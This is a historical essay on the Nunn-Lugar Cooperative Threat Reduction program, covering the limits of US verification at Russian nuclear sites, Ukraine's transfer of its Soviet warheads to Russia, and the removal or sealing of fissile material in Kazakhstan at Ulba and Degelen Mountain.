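The missile base at Pervomaysk, about 150 miles south of Kyiv, is the program's best-known success. Bernstein and Wood's *The Origins of Nunn-Lugar and Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2010) opens with Ashton Carter's memory of four visits there between 1994 and 1996. The visits seem to match four stages in the destruction of a single silo, and Defense Secretary William Perry also attended all four.

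The silo held an SS-19, a liquid-fueled missile with six warheads and a range of 10,000 kilometers. Ukraine had 130 of these missiles, in thirteen regiments of ten, and its government decided in November 1993 to eliminate them first. The month before, Ukrainian and American program managers had met for ten days in Kyiv and agreed that the work would require railroad cranes, mobile cranes, all-terrain vehicles, cutters, emergency radios, training and maintenance. An office in Ukraine's Defense Ministry drafted the country's requirements, and the two governments wrote them into an implementing agreement signed on December 5.

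The 43rd Rocket Army did not wait for the deliveries. It began with its own trucks and cranes, but it had equipped itself to keep missiles ready for launch, and it could not take them apart quickly without help. Its commander, General Vladimir Mikhtyuk, reckoned that clearing one silo took eight days:

1. Technicians took the warheads off the missile while it stood in the silo.
2. They spent the next three days draining the propellants.
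3. For two days they worked inside the silo, removing sensitive equipment and preparing the missile.
4. On the seventh day a crane lifted the missile onto a transporter.
5. On the eighth they drained the last of the fuel and drove the missile to the main base.

Safety specialists from the Soviet factories and design offices that made the warheads had to take part, and guards escorted the warheads to a depot.

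At the silo Perry and Carter visited, the process took much longer. Crews removed the warheads in March 1994 and the missile a year later, as Kozaryn reported in *Reaping Wheat, Not War in Central Ukraine* (1996). Taking the warheads off had already ended the immediate danger, so there was less hurry about the missile. On January 5, 1996, Perry and the defense ministers of Ukraine and Russia turned three keys in a specially built detonator and blew up the empty silo. The previous autumn the Russian minister, Pavel Grachev, had helped Perry blow up a Minuteman II silo in Missouri. (Kozaryn credits Pervomaysk with 176 missiles, but that is the total for all of Ukraine.)

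The ministers had also planned to visit the first family in an American-funded housing project for former officers, but bad weather prevented it. About 100 families were due to move in by June, when the ministers would return. Perry had promised to turn the missile field into a wheat field. On June 4 the three men planted sunflowers there instead, on the site of Silo 110, one of 160 silos the program was dismantling in Ukraine, according to the caption to the U.S. Department of War's *Perry, Shmarov and Grachev plant sunflowers at a former Ukraine missile site*. A photograph published with Krol's *In Memoriam*, a diplomat's tribute to Carter, shows Carter there too.

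Anyone standing in that field could see that the silo was gone. But the last trainload of warheads had left Ukraine for Russia four days before the planting, and no visitor to Pervomaysk could tell what Russia did with the six warheads from this missile.

### What each kind of check could prove

The Americans had several ways of checking, and each could answer only some questions.

| Check | What the visitors did | What it could prove | What it could not prove |
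|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and examination | A Pentagon team counted supplied equipment and read the records | The equipment was where it should be | That anyone had destroyed a weapon |
| Project visit | Program managers and contractors watched the work and accepted it before payment | Workers had finished a particular job | What happened at sites they did not visit |
| START inspection | Treaty inspectors counted deployed missiles and checked their elimination | The delivery vehicle was gone | What happened to its warheads |

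American intelligence agencies added what they could learn without asking permission.

A GAO example from Ukraine shows the limits of counting equipment. In October 2000 a project manager visited a missile elimination site and saw 16 of the 33 American dump trucks. An audit team counted 17 at the same site in December. Both relied on paperwork for the rest, and even a full count would have revealed nothing about the missiles.

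START inspections verified that missiles and silos had been destroyed. But neither START treaty provided any check on stocks of warheads or on their destruction, as a Russian article pointed out in *Yaderny Kontrol Digest* (1999), the journal of the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute.

The Pentagon could audit each project no more than three times a year and had to give thirty days' notice, which gave any host who wanted to hide something a month to do it. The audit teams spent their time on inventory and did not assess whether a project was achieving anything, because that was not part of their job. At a business center in Reutov, near Moscow, GAO's staff watched one team check about $270,000 worth of office equipment.

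From 1999, Russia refused even these modest audits wherever the equipment was for eliminating missiles, bombers and submarines or for storing fissile material. The Pentagon considered this a violation of Russia's obligations. But Russia usually still let program managers into the same sites, and those managers decided whether contractors got paid. Seven of the thirteen audits the Pentagon had scheduled in Russia for 2000 never took place. Program officials told GAO that this did not matter because they could account for the equipment without the audits.

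GAO concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably account for at least 95 percent of the program's $2.5 billion. Most of the money had gone on services, though, which are easy to account for because an American has to accept the work before paying. The remaining 5 percent would be $125 million, more than a third of the $340 million spent on equipment. So the unchecked share of the equipment could have been much larger than 5 percent, and it included equipment for storing and moving nuclear warheads.

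Congress got little help from the Pentagon's own reports. According to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction*, the first five all concluded that the recipients were using the aid as intended. The report for 1999 reached Congress almost a year late, after members had considered the next year's budget.

Counting equipment also does not show that it improves security. The Congressional Budget Office (1999) estimated that about $10 million could secure the material at one Russian storage site, but warned that this would achieve little if nobody maintained the equipment or the guards had to leave their posts to look for food. The Energy Department later set up joint visits with the Russians to check whether its systems still worked, and looked into unattended monitoring equipment, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

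### Buildings with fissile material

As of January 2003, the Energy Department had identified 243 buildings in Russia that needed better protection against the theft of fissile material, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003).

| Type of site | Buildings | Work finished | Share finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian sites and naval fuel stores | 110 | 85 | 77% |
| Nuclear weapons complex | 133 | 14 | 11% |

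The weapons complex was a network of ten closed cities that made, repaired and dismantled warheads. It held most of Russia's estimated 600 metric tons of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, and some of its buildings contained several tons each. The Energy Department had no access to 98 of the complex's 133 buildings, or 74 percent. The department had not started work at the four plants where Russia assembled and dismantled its warheads. Over ten years it had helped protect about 228 tons, or 38 percent of the total, but most of the rest was in buildings it could not enter.

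The department wanted access because its experts needed to know what material a building held, design a system to suit it, and confirm that workers had installed the system properly and were using it. Before the department strictly enforced its access rule, it had spent about $1 million on a building in the closed city of Snezhinsk that none of its staff had ever entered. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that American monitoring equipment arrived in 1998 at Sarov, where Russia made and dismantled warheads, but sat unused because Russia would not let in the experts who were to install it. A strict access rule avoided such waste, but it also left some of Russia's most dangerous material with its old protection.

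In September 2001 the department signed an access agreement with the Ministry of Atomic Energy, expecting it to give Americans access to several new buildings. The agreement mostly set which Americans could visit, how many, and for how long. In July 2002 the ministry used it to keep GAO's auditors out of two sites because their names were not on the list of approved visitors.

With so many buildings closed, the department spent more on guards, transport, maintenance and help with writing regulations. The share of its funds spent on securing buildings fell from an average of 72 percent between 1993 and 2000 to 43 percent in 2001 and 2002. The department denied that progress had slowed and pointed to the growing number of contracts it had signed. GAO replied that many of the contracts were small and that some had nothing to do with securing buildings. GAO had the better argument, since the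 department measured progress in buildings and tons in its own strategic plan.

The two sides tried substitutes. Russian staff supplied video and photographs of part of another building in Snezhinsk, and American experts used them to look for weaknesses. By early 2003 the department had not repeated this anywhere else. It also offered to pay for central storage buildings, so Russia could move material out of many closed buildings into one that Americans had helped design. This had worked at a civilian plant in Novosibirsk, where one new building replaced nine dilapidated ones. In the weapons complex, the ministry had agreed to the idea for at least one site but had not signed a final agreement.

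Work continued for another decade. When Russia ended most of this cooperation in late 2014, the Energy Department had completed many but not all of its planned improvements, according to the news site HSToday.

### Warhead stores

The Pentagon dealt with the 12th Main Directorate, the branch of Russia's Defense Ministry that looks after nuclear warheads. The directorate would not say how many storage sites it had or where they were, only that it needed 123 kilometers of fencing for 52 locations. The Pentagon bought the fencing, with sensors, and began delivering it in late 1997. Russia had agreed to install it at its own expense.

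By the spring of 2002 the directorate reported that it had installed 42 kilometers of the fence. It lacked the money for experienced contractors, who would have cost about $1 million a kilometer, and the Pentagon refused to pay for work it could not inspect. Both positions were reasonable, but they left most of the fence, which was meant to protect nuclear warheads, unused.

The Pentagon wanted access to the perimeters, gates and guardhouses of the warhead stores, where most of the improvements would go, and said it had no need to enter the bunkers. Russia admitted Pentagon staff to two demonstration sites and otherwise refused. The Pentagon spent $35 million testing better security systems at a training center near Moscow, but because of the refusal it could not install them at any of the stores. The systems would have helped against thieves inside the force, whom a senior Russian defense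 official had called the greatest threat to the warheads. In February 2003 the two defense ministries signed an access agreement, and the Pentagon planned to start work at eight sites that spring.

The Pentagon accepted photographs of equipment already in the stores. An American team gave Russian officials a camera, film, instructions and a unique label that had to appear in every picture. The officials went to the site, photographed the equipment and brought the pictures back to the team, which compared them with its inventory. One picture from January 2001 shows a heavy container for moving warheads, with the label taped to its side. Others show a fire truck and a small tractor. The Russians also brought warhead railcars to places where Americans could look at them.

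The label made it hard to reuse an old photograph, so the photographs were decent evidence that Russia still had the equipment. They were weaker evidence of where it was, because a container looks much the same in any shed. They couldn't show whether anyone used the equipment between American requests for photographs.

The Energy Department did far better with the Russian Navy, which asked it in 1998 for help securing warheads. By January 2003 it had improved security at 33 of the 36 sites where the Navy wanted help. Its staff had visited all but nine of them, some as many as four times. Many of the sites were working bases where crews attached warheads to missiles or loaded them onto submarines.

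This time Washington pulled back, because officials worried that better security at working bases might also make Russia's nuclear forces more effective. In January 2003 new guidelines ruled out further help at most of these bases, and the Energy Department had to stop at many sites after the first round of improvements. The worry was consistent with what Congress had heard in 1991, but acting on it meant the United States gave up access at some of the few warhead sites where it had any.

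### The plutonium store at Mayak

The hardest argument over verification concerned Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals. Russian officials said in the early 1990s that a shortage of secure storage might prevent them from dismantling warheads. American agencies could not confirm this, but the Pentagon agreed in 1992 to help design a storage facility for the fissile material and in 1993 to help build it.

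The costs soon shifted to the United States. The Pentagon had planned to pay about $275 million, half the cost of two buildings with room for 50,000 containers. In April 1998 Russia said it could not contribute significant funds. The revised plan was for one building with room for 25,000 containers, at a cost to the United States of $413 million, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999). The opening was delayed from 1999 to 2002. If the Pentagon added the second building and helped prepare, pack and transport the plutonium, the total could reach almost $1.3 billion. Russia also asked for a garage, a car wash and a bus station, but the Pentagon refused.

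The United States wanted to know that the plutonium had come from dismantled warheads, that Russia would not put it back into new ones, and that it was safe from thieves. Without the first assurance, a full store at Mayak would not have been evidence of disarmament, because Russia could have filled it with spare plutonium and kept every warhead.

Russian negotiators offered written pledges that the material came from weapons, and agreed to measurements showing that it was weapons grade, meaning pure enough for a warhead. Those measurements could not show that it had been in one. Measuring the shape of the pieces would have given the Americans the better evidence they wanted, but Russia planned to reshape all of them before they reached Mayak. It said it wanted to keep the original shapes from inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, most of whose members have no nuclear weapons.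 That was a fair concern, since the shape of a warhead component could help someone design a bomb.

The Americans asked to take measurements at the reshaping plant. Russia refused, partly because the United States was not paying for anything there. The Pentagon then decided that if it ever paid to prepare the plutonium, it would make those measurements a condition.

The two sides made more progress on what would happen inside the store. A draft agreement from early 1999 would have allowed six American inspections a year. Inspectors could download data from the sensors that tracked each container on its way in. Each year they could choose up to 120 storage shafts at random, about 4 percent of the total, check the tags on the containers and scan one container from each shaft. Russia would promise not to remove material, except in an emergency, without first agreeing on ways to assure the United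 States that the material would not go back into weapons.

Random sampling is a sensible way to catch large-scale cheating. If Russia had secretly emptied a tenth of the shafts, the chance of 120 random picks missing all of them would have been less than one in 100,000. A few missing containers could easily have escaped notice, but they would not have been enough to rebuild the Soviet arsenal. The draft could therefore have given good evidence that the plutonium stayed in the building, but almost none about where it had come from. Russia was also reluctant to explain how it would guard the building, although preventing theft was one of the reasons for building it.

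Congress had tried to force an agreement by barring the Pentagon from committing any 1998 funds to Mayak until the two governments settled how the United States could verify the store's use. But earlier funds were already paying for construction, and Russia had less reason to concede on access once it could see the building going up.

### Why Russia opened some sites and closed others

Secrecy explains much of the pattern. Russia was most open at civilian plants and naval fuel stores, where visitors could learn little about weapons, and most closed at the plants that built warheads. It was also relatively open where foreigners already had a right to inspect. START inspectors were visiting missile bases before many Nunn-Lugar projects began. The Pentagon had good access to two chemical weapons depots, and its officials said this was because Russia had declared its stockpile and international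 inspectors already came. A visit to some closed biological sites, by contrast, risked exposing a weapons program that Russia did not want to discuss.

Missile inspections were also reciprocal, and Grachev could go to Missouri and blow up an American silo. But the umbrella agreement gave the United States the right to examine its aid in Russia without giving Russia a similar right in the United States, so a Russian officer could reasonably see an audit as an inspection that only the losing side had to accept.

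But secrecy cannot explain why the Russian Navy let Energy Department teams onto piers where it loaded warheads onto submarines, while the 12th Main Directorate would not show the Pentagon where it had put up a fence. American officials suggested that the Navy was more comfortable with civilian experts than the directorate was with Pentagon staff, and that Russian law might treat long-term stores as more sensitive than working bases. Both explanations are plausible, but the simplest difference is that the Navy had asked for the help and chosen the sites itself.

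The refusals after 1999 also suggest that Russian officials weighed what they would get for granting access. They usually admitted program managers, who could release payments, and turned away auditors, who could only report problems. The United States therefore had some leverage at sites where the people in charge wanted money or equipment and had the authority to let visitors in. It had much less in the weapons complex, where officials told GAO that they would probably never let Americans into the most sensitive areas.

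## How did Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the weapons they inherited?

When the Soviet Union dissolved, more than 3,000 strategic warheads were in three new countries that could guard them but not order their use. By the end of 1996, all the warheads had gone to Russia. Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to this fairly quickly. Ukraine, which had the most, bargained for two years and wanted much more than help with the cost of dismantling.

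### What the three countries had, and what they controlled

*The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011) lists the long-range forces on each country's soil. Steven Pifer was an American diplomat on the team that negotiated with Ukraine.

| Country | Missiles | Warheads per missile | Bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 130 SS-19, 46 SS-24 | 6 on the SS-19, 10 on the SS-24 | 44 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18 | Up to 10 | About 40 |
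| Belarus | 81 SS-25 (mobile) | 1 | None |

Under the agreement of December 1991, launch authority stayed in Moscow, and the leaders of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had only a veto. The position in Ukraine became less clear in April 1992, when its Defense Ministry claimed "administrative control" of the missiles and the officers who stayed joined the Ukrainian military. Ukrainian crews then ran the missiles from day to day. Both governments said that a launch from Ukraine required orders from Russian headquarters and from the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk. At one meeting Kravchuk held out an envelope that he said contained his codes. But Kyiv could not start a launch, though it could perhaps block one. According to the Pentagon's official history, as quoted by the Cato Institute, nobody denied Moscow's authority over launches.

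Ukraine had more control over the warheads in storage. In the autumn of 1993, American officials mentioned in passing that Russian troops must be guarding the bunkers that held spare missile warheads and the warheads for cruise missiles. The Ukrainians replied that all the guards were Ukrainian. Russian commanders had served alongside these men and weren't especially worried, but they had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

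Soon after independence, senior officers of the 43rd Rocket Army spent a day with Ukrainian officials working out what a national nuclear force would require. Ukraine would need its own launch system and a supply of tritium, a gas that boosts a nuclear explosion and decays over time. It had no test site and no Soviet test data to show whether aging warheads still worked. Many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service lives by the late 1990s. Replacing all this would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government concluded it should give the weapons up but kept the review secret, probably because publishing it would have weakened its bargaining position.

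### The Lisbon Protocol

The United States had signed START with the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. Some officials in the Bush administration, including some in the Pentagon, thought a nuclear Ukraine might be a useful check on Russia. But Secretary of State James Baker wanted only one nuclear power in the former Soviet Union, and nobody in the government openly challenged him.

American diplomats first proposed that the United States deal only with Russia and leave it to settle matters with Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Russia liked this idea, but the other three wanted to sign as equals. By April 1992 the United States was negotiating a protocol among all five countries.

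Meanwhile, Russia was removing the tactical weapons. Kravchuk stopped the shipments in March, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling what it received. They resumed within a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians monitor the dismantling. On May 6 Kravchuk told reporters in Washington that about half the tactical weapons had left Ukraine. The next day he said they had all left, except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet. Either his own ministry hadn't told him that the rest were gone, or the Russians had taken them without telling his government.

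Baker and representatives of the four states signed the protocol in Lisbon on May 23, after a difficult telephone call between Baker and Ukraine's foreign minister. It made Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus parties to START. The last three also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In separate letters, their leaders promised to eliminate all the nuclear weapons on their soil within the seven years START allowed. Part of the attraction for Ukraine was being recognized as a successor to the Soviet Union. As of 2011, the protocol was still the only legal document in which Moscow had accepted that status.

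Belarus and Kazakhstan mostly kept to this plan. Belarus joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, and its mobile missiles went to Russia. Kazakhstan wavered at first, arguing that it deserved to count as a temporary nuclear state because the Soviets had tested weapons on its soil since 1949, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*. President Nursultan Nazarbayev dropped the idea by May 1992, at least partly because he was horrified by the damage from the tests, which had contaminated much of the country's northeast. Kazakhstan joined the treaty in February 1994, and the last warheads left in 1995.

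### Ukraine hesitates

Russia's parliament ratified START in late 1992 on the condition that it would take effect only after all three countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine could therefore delay the largest arms reduction ever negotiated, and its parliament began to see the advantages this gave it.

The argument was mainly about who owned the weapons. In April 1993, 162 of the 450 deputies in Ukraine's parliament called the country a nuclear state. In July the parliament voted 226 to 15 for a foreign policy doctrine that claimed the weapons as Ukraine's own. The same month, Russia's parliament voted unanimously that Sevastopol, the main port in Ukrainian Crimea, was a Russian city. Kravchuk then said Ukraine would keep its 46 SS-24s, the more modern missiles, which a Ukrainian factory had built.

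Russia replied that a country which owned nuclear weapons could not join the treaty as a non-nuclear state. It claimed the warheads but accepted that the missiles, bombers and silos belonged to Ukraine, which meant that Ukraine would have to pay to destroy them. American officials tried to avoid the question of who owned the warheads. They held that Ukraine was entitled to the commercial value of the uranium inside them either way.

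In September, Kravchuk and Yeltsin agreed at Massandra, in Crimea, that Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia within two years of ratifying START, and that Russia would return the uranium as reactor fuel. The deal collapsed almost at once. Critics in Kyiv said Kravchuk had given up too much, and one of his advisers reportedly crossed out the word "all" in the promise to transfer the warheads. On November 18 the Ukrainian parliament ratified START with so many conditions that Ukraine would have eliminated only 42 percent of its warheads and 36 percent of its launchers.

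By then Washington had changed its approach. Until June it had refused to release any Nunn-Lugar money to Ukraine before the parliament ratified the Lisbon Protocol and approved joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then offered to start releasing it as soon as Ukraine began removing warheads from missiles, and that summer Ukrainian crews began with 20 SS-19s. American officials also began talking to Kyiv about trade, economic reform and a lasting relationship. Pifer thinks Washington's earlier fixation on the weapons had probably made them more valuable to Ukrainian politicians. That seems right, since a government that expects to be ignored once it disarms has a good reason to delay.

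### The Trilateral Statement

In December 1993, American officials and a Russian deputy foreign minister flew to Kyiv together on a Pentagon plane to make sure Ukraine was telling both governments the same thing. Negotiators settled most of the agreement's text in Washington on January 3 and 4. On each of the two remaining points, one side could make a promise only in private.

Ukraine promised to send off its last warhead by June 1, 1996, but Kravchuk feared how his parliament would react to such an early date. Russia promised to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the tactical weapons it had taken in 1992, but didn't want other former Soviet republics to ask for the same. The Americans suggested that the three presidents put these promises in private letters.

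Kravchuk had second thoughts on January 12, while Bill Clinton was stopping in Kyiv on his way to Moscow. Clinton warned him that backing out would badly damage relations with the United States. The next evening Clinton had to talk Yeltsin out of reopening the deal as well. The three presidents signed it on January 14, 1994, on these terms:

- Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia for dismantling, including at least 200 in the first ten months.
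- Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel made from an equivalent amount of uranium, starting with 100 tons in the same ten months.
- The United States would advance Russia $60 million to get the shipments started, and would later deduct it from payments for uranium it was buying from Russia.
- The United States would provide Ukraine with at least $175 million from the Nunn-Lugar program.
- The United States, Russia and Britain would give Ukraine security assurances once it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START took effect.

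In February, Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed, without American help, on monthly schedules for warheads and fuel. They also agreed that Russia would write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt in exchange for the tactical weapons, and that Ukrainian experts could watch Russia dismantle the strategic warheads. Russia did not want to discuss dismantling in front of Americans, but the Ukrainian experts were former colleagues who already knew many of the secrets. And they had a right to check the work because Ukraine was giving up the warheads.

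The first 60 warheads left in March 1994. The last two trains left on May 31, 1996, a day before the secret deadline.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine had asked for security guarantees since 1992 and in July 1993 proposed a treaty. The Americans refused because a treaty would need the Senate's approval and could imply a commitment like the one they gave their NATO allies. Baker's aides had found a less demanding alternative. They collected promises the United States had already made to every European state or to every non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and put them in a document addressed to Ukraine. Because Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance", American officials stated for the negotiating record that the word meant only "assurance", the weaker of the two.

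The Ukrainian parliament approved joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty on November 16, 1994, by 301 to 8, but again described Ukraine as the owner of nuclear weapons. Russia objected, and diplomats worked until the early hours of December 5 on a note in which Ukraine stated that it was joining as a state without nuclear weapons. Later that morning in Budapest, Ukraine handed over the note, and the United States, Russia, Britain and Ukraine signed the memorandum. START took effect at the same ceremony.

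The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic coercion against it, and not to attack it with nuclear weapons. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against it. The signatories would consult if questions arose about these commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine. The Security Council clause did not cover an invasion with conventional weapons, and Russia has a veto on the Council. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar memoranda.

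### What the Nunn-Lugar money paid for

| What Ukraine wanted | What it got | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition as a successor state | An equal place in the Lisbon Protocol | All the signatories |
| The value of the uranium in strategic warheads | Reactor fuel | Russia, with an American advance |
| The value of the uranium in tactical warheads | $400 million to $520 million off its energy debt | Russia |
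| Help with destroying missiles, silos and bombers | At least $175 million to begin with | The Nunn-Lugar program |
| Protection from Russia | Written assurances | The United States, Russia and Britain |

The program's first contribution was smaller than the debt Russia forgave, although Russia had little prospect of collecting that debt. Money alone also did not secure an agreement. President Bush had offered Ukraine Nunn-Lugar aid by the end of 1992 and Clinton repeated the offer in January 1993, but Ukraine's demands then grew for most of a year. Ukraine agreed after Washington added the fuel, the assurances and the prospect of normal relations, and made clear that Ukraine would be isolated if it refused.

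Ukraine's economy was close to free fall, so without outside money its government could have agreed to everything and still left the missiles in the ground, with a good excuse for doing so. The Nunn-Lugar program paid for much of the destruction, including that of the silos at Pervomaysk, and Ukraine eliminated its last silo in 2001. The money made the agreement affordable to carry out, but Ukraine agreed mainly for the other items in the table.

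### Project Sapphire

Kazakhstan also had fissile material that was not in warheads. In 1992, officials taking stock of what the Soviets had left found a store of highly enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in the east of the country. Even the local authorities had not known about it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The uranium was left over from a Soviet submarine project. The US government learned of it in the fall of 1993.

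In March 1994 Andrew Weber, a young American diplomat, visited the plant with a nuclear expert. Their hosts took them to a building that contained uranium metal rods. The building had an old-fashioned padlock on the door, according to RFE/RL (2026).

The Americans decided to take the uranium away. An advance team went to Kazakhstan in August to plan the route from the plant to an airfield. The Pentagon team's leader later told the *Manassas Journal Messenger*, in *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*, that he feared terrorists or a hostile government would reach the uranium first if word spread. He also feared that a worker would steal some to sell. American law required a public environmental assessment, so more and more people found out.

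A team of 25 Americans moved the uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Project Sapphire* (2014). Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022) describes trucks leaving the plant at three o'clock on a November morning with nearly 600 kilograms of it. They drove over black ice to the airfield, where crews loaded the uranium onto C-5 transport planes. It went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the U.S. government planned to dilute it until it was unusable in weapons. The United States bought the uranium from Kazakhstan and announced the operation on November 23.

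Frontline's *Project Sapphire* estimates that the uranium was enough for about 25 Hiroshima-type bombs. Published figures for the total range from 581 to 604 kilograms, a difference almost large enough for another bomb at 24 kilograms each.

In the 1991 debate, Malcolm Wallop had suggested that the United States take ownership of Soviet fissile material and remove it. This worked very well at Ulba, because once the uranium was gone, nobody had to inspect fences or worry about whether guards would still be paid in five years. But Kazakhstan had no use for the uranium, and President Nazarbayev wanted it gone. NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* cites Kazakh accounts that he initiated the project and that Russia knew all about it. Russia would have been very unlikely to sell the material in its own weapons plants on such terms.

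### Degelen Mountain

The plutonium at Degelen Mountain was harder to deal with because only Russia knew where it was. The mountain is part of the Semipalatinsk Test Site in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union conducted 456 nuclear tests, 209 of them in 181 tunnels under Degelen. A full nuclear explosion scatters the fissile material through tons of rock, but some devices had failed to go off. In other experiments, scientists had used ordinary explosives to study how plutonium behaves or to check that a warhead would survive an accident. The failed devices and these experiments left plutonium that a thief could recover.

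Harrell and Hoffman (2013), in *Plutonium Mountain*, reconstruct the cleanup from documents and interviews with American, Russian and Kazakh participants. After the Soviet collapse, unemployed local people started digging up the site for copper cable and steel rails. When a Kazakh metallurgist, Kairat Kadyrzhanov, warned some of them about radiation in 1995, one answered that his wife and children were starving. The scavengers were soon using heavy mining machinery and carrying guns.

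An American project had already begun closing the tunnels at Degelen in 1993, at a cost of $6 million, to prevent anyone from resuming tests there. Its teams could go no more than 50 meters inside. *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) lists 194 of 194 test tunnels and holes as sealed in the program's final scorecard. But by 2003 scavengers had broken into more than 70 percent of the Degelen tunnels. The score was accurate for the project's purpose, but it misled many American officials into thinking the material was safe.

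Siegfried Hecker, who had recently retired as director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited the site in April 1998. He expected to see men on camels pulling at cables but found miles of trenches. In an account for the Stanley Center (2023), he recalled that his hosts were not sure they had a legal right to stop the digging. He estimated that the area might hold 200 kilograms of plutonium, enough for at least a dozen bombs.

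In July Hecker took his photographs to Sarov, the Russian weapons laboratory formerly known as Arzamas-16. Its director, Radi Ilkaev, told him Russia never wanted to go back to Semipalatinsk. The Russians were afraid Kazakhstan would make them pay for a cleanup. Hecker showed him the photographs of the trenches. Ilkaev looked at them in silence, then said he would have someone talk to Hecker in the morning. At the second Russian weapons laboratory, a senior scientist told Hecker that the idea sounded like intelligence gathering.

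Russia released its information in stages over the next seven years.

| Date | What the Russians revealed | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | The kinds of experiments at the site, and that some devices had failed to explode | Hecker showed them the photographs |
| 1999–2000 | The danger from plutonium in shallow holes near the mountain | Scientists from the three countries signed an agreement on field studies |
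| 2003 | Three steel test chambers in a bunker | The work on the holes was nearly finished, and a survey showed how many tunnels scavengers had entered |
| 2004–05 | Three more chambers, inside the mountain | The work in the bunker had gone well |
| April 2005 | A list of the remaining sites, with about 100 kilograms of plutonium and parts of nuclear weapons | Crews had secured all six chambers |

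The Americans had to confirm that a hole at Degelen contained plutonium before they paid to seal it. But their spectrometer could also reveal the plutonium's exact mix of isotopes, which Russia kept secret. In 2000 the scientists agreed that the Americans could look at the reading just long enough to see that plutonium was there. They would then erase the data and bury any samples. Russia had refused comparable measurements for the store at Mayak. At Degelen the Americans only needed to know whether plutonium was present, and they could check that without learning anything about Russian warheads.

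In 2003, Russian officials disclosed the locations of only three experiments, as a test of whether the Americans would use the work for spying. Individuals on both sides also mattered. Byron Ristvet, the American project manager, became close friends with a Russian engineer who had overseen the digging of many of the tunnels, although they barely spoke each other's language. Vladimir Kutsenko, a former head of security at the test site, lobbied his superiors in Moscow to release the remaining locations. He sometimes called the Americans from his car so that he could speak freely.

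The Russians had reason to be suspicious, because the project did serve American intelligence, though apparently not by exposing Russian weapon designs. Ristvet said he was never tempted to spy, but American analysts studied satellite pictures of the work, guessed what the crews were doing, and checked their guesses against his trip reports. They hoped this would help them understand underground digging in Iran, China and North Korea.

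Most of the work was burying the plutonium more securely. Crews put a concrete dome over the shallow holes. They drilled down from the surface into one chamber inside the mountain and pumped in cement mixed with iron, to make the plutonium harder to extract. The most dangerous finds in 2005 were weapon components that could have helped someone build an advanced bomb. The United States offered to pay for their return to Russia. After a year, Russia agreed to take two of the three pieces and seal the third in concrete. In 2007 a wall collapsed during the recovery, and five Russian scientists in protective suits went in to fetch the material themselves.

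This gradual approach took years, during which thieves could still reach the plutonium. Work on the dome stopped in 2001 because the new Bush administration was reviewing the whole program and the American umbrella agreement with Kazakhstan had lapsed. Scavengers could see from the half-built dome where to dig, and they broke into some of the holes. Russian scientists had made a rough inventory beforehand and used it to conclude that nothing was missing. Scavengers also opened one of the steel chambers in the bunker. The Russians inspected it without Americans present and reported no theft.

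The three governments also hid the plutonium from the International Atomic Energy Agency's formal inspection system, although Kazakhstan had a legal duty to declare it. They called it "nuclear waste" in their documents, and because Russian law prohibited importing nuclear waste, most of the plutonium could not go back to Russia.

The scientists had achieved what a formal negotiation probably could not have, but the work sped up greatly once presidents took an interest. At a summit in 2010, Barack Obama, Dmitry Medvedev and Nazarbayev agreed to finish within two years. Four crews began working at a time instead of one, and they kept working through the winter. They finished in October 2012. The project had taken 17 years and cost $150 million. A Kazakh survey soon found five more areas with plutonium near the mountain.

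### Did Ukraine give up a usable deterrent?

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, breaking the Budapest commitments both times. Critics have since asked whether Ukraine could have kept its weapons and whether doing so would have deterred Russia (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

In the summer of 1993, John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons. He wrote that Ukraine could not defend itself against Russia with conventional forces, that no Western country would give it a serious guarantee, and that only nuclear weapons could reliably keep the peace. He was right about the guarantee. Pifer, writing three years before Russia took Crimea, recalled that few people in the 1990s saw a risk of a major military clash, an assumption that had made disarming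 seem to carry little risk.

But Mearsheimer's argument depended on Ukraine having a deterrent or being able to get one in time. In *Inheriting the Bomb*, Harvard researcher Mariana Budjeryn found that Kyiv had neither operational control of the weapons nor the fuel industry to sustain its own program, according to NTI. Most Ukrainian leaders thought keeping the weapons might be more dangerous than it was worth, The Washington Times (2023) reports. Budjeryn writes that if Ukraine had refused to give them up, "it is doubtful whether it would be a country at all" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft, 2023).

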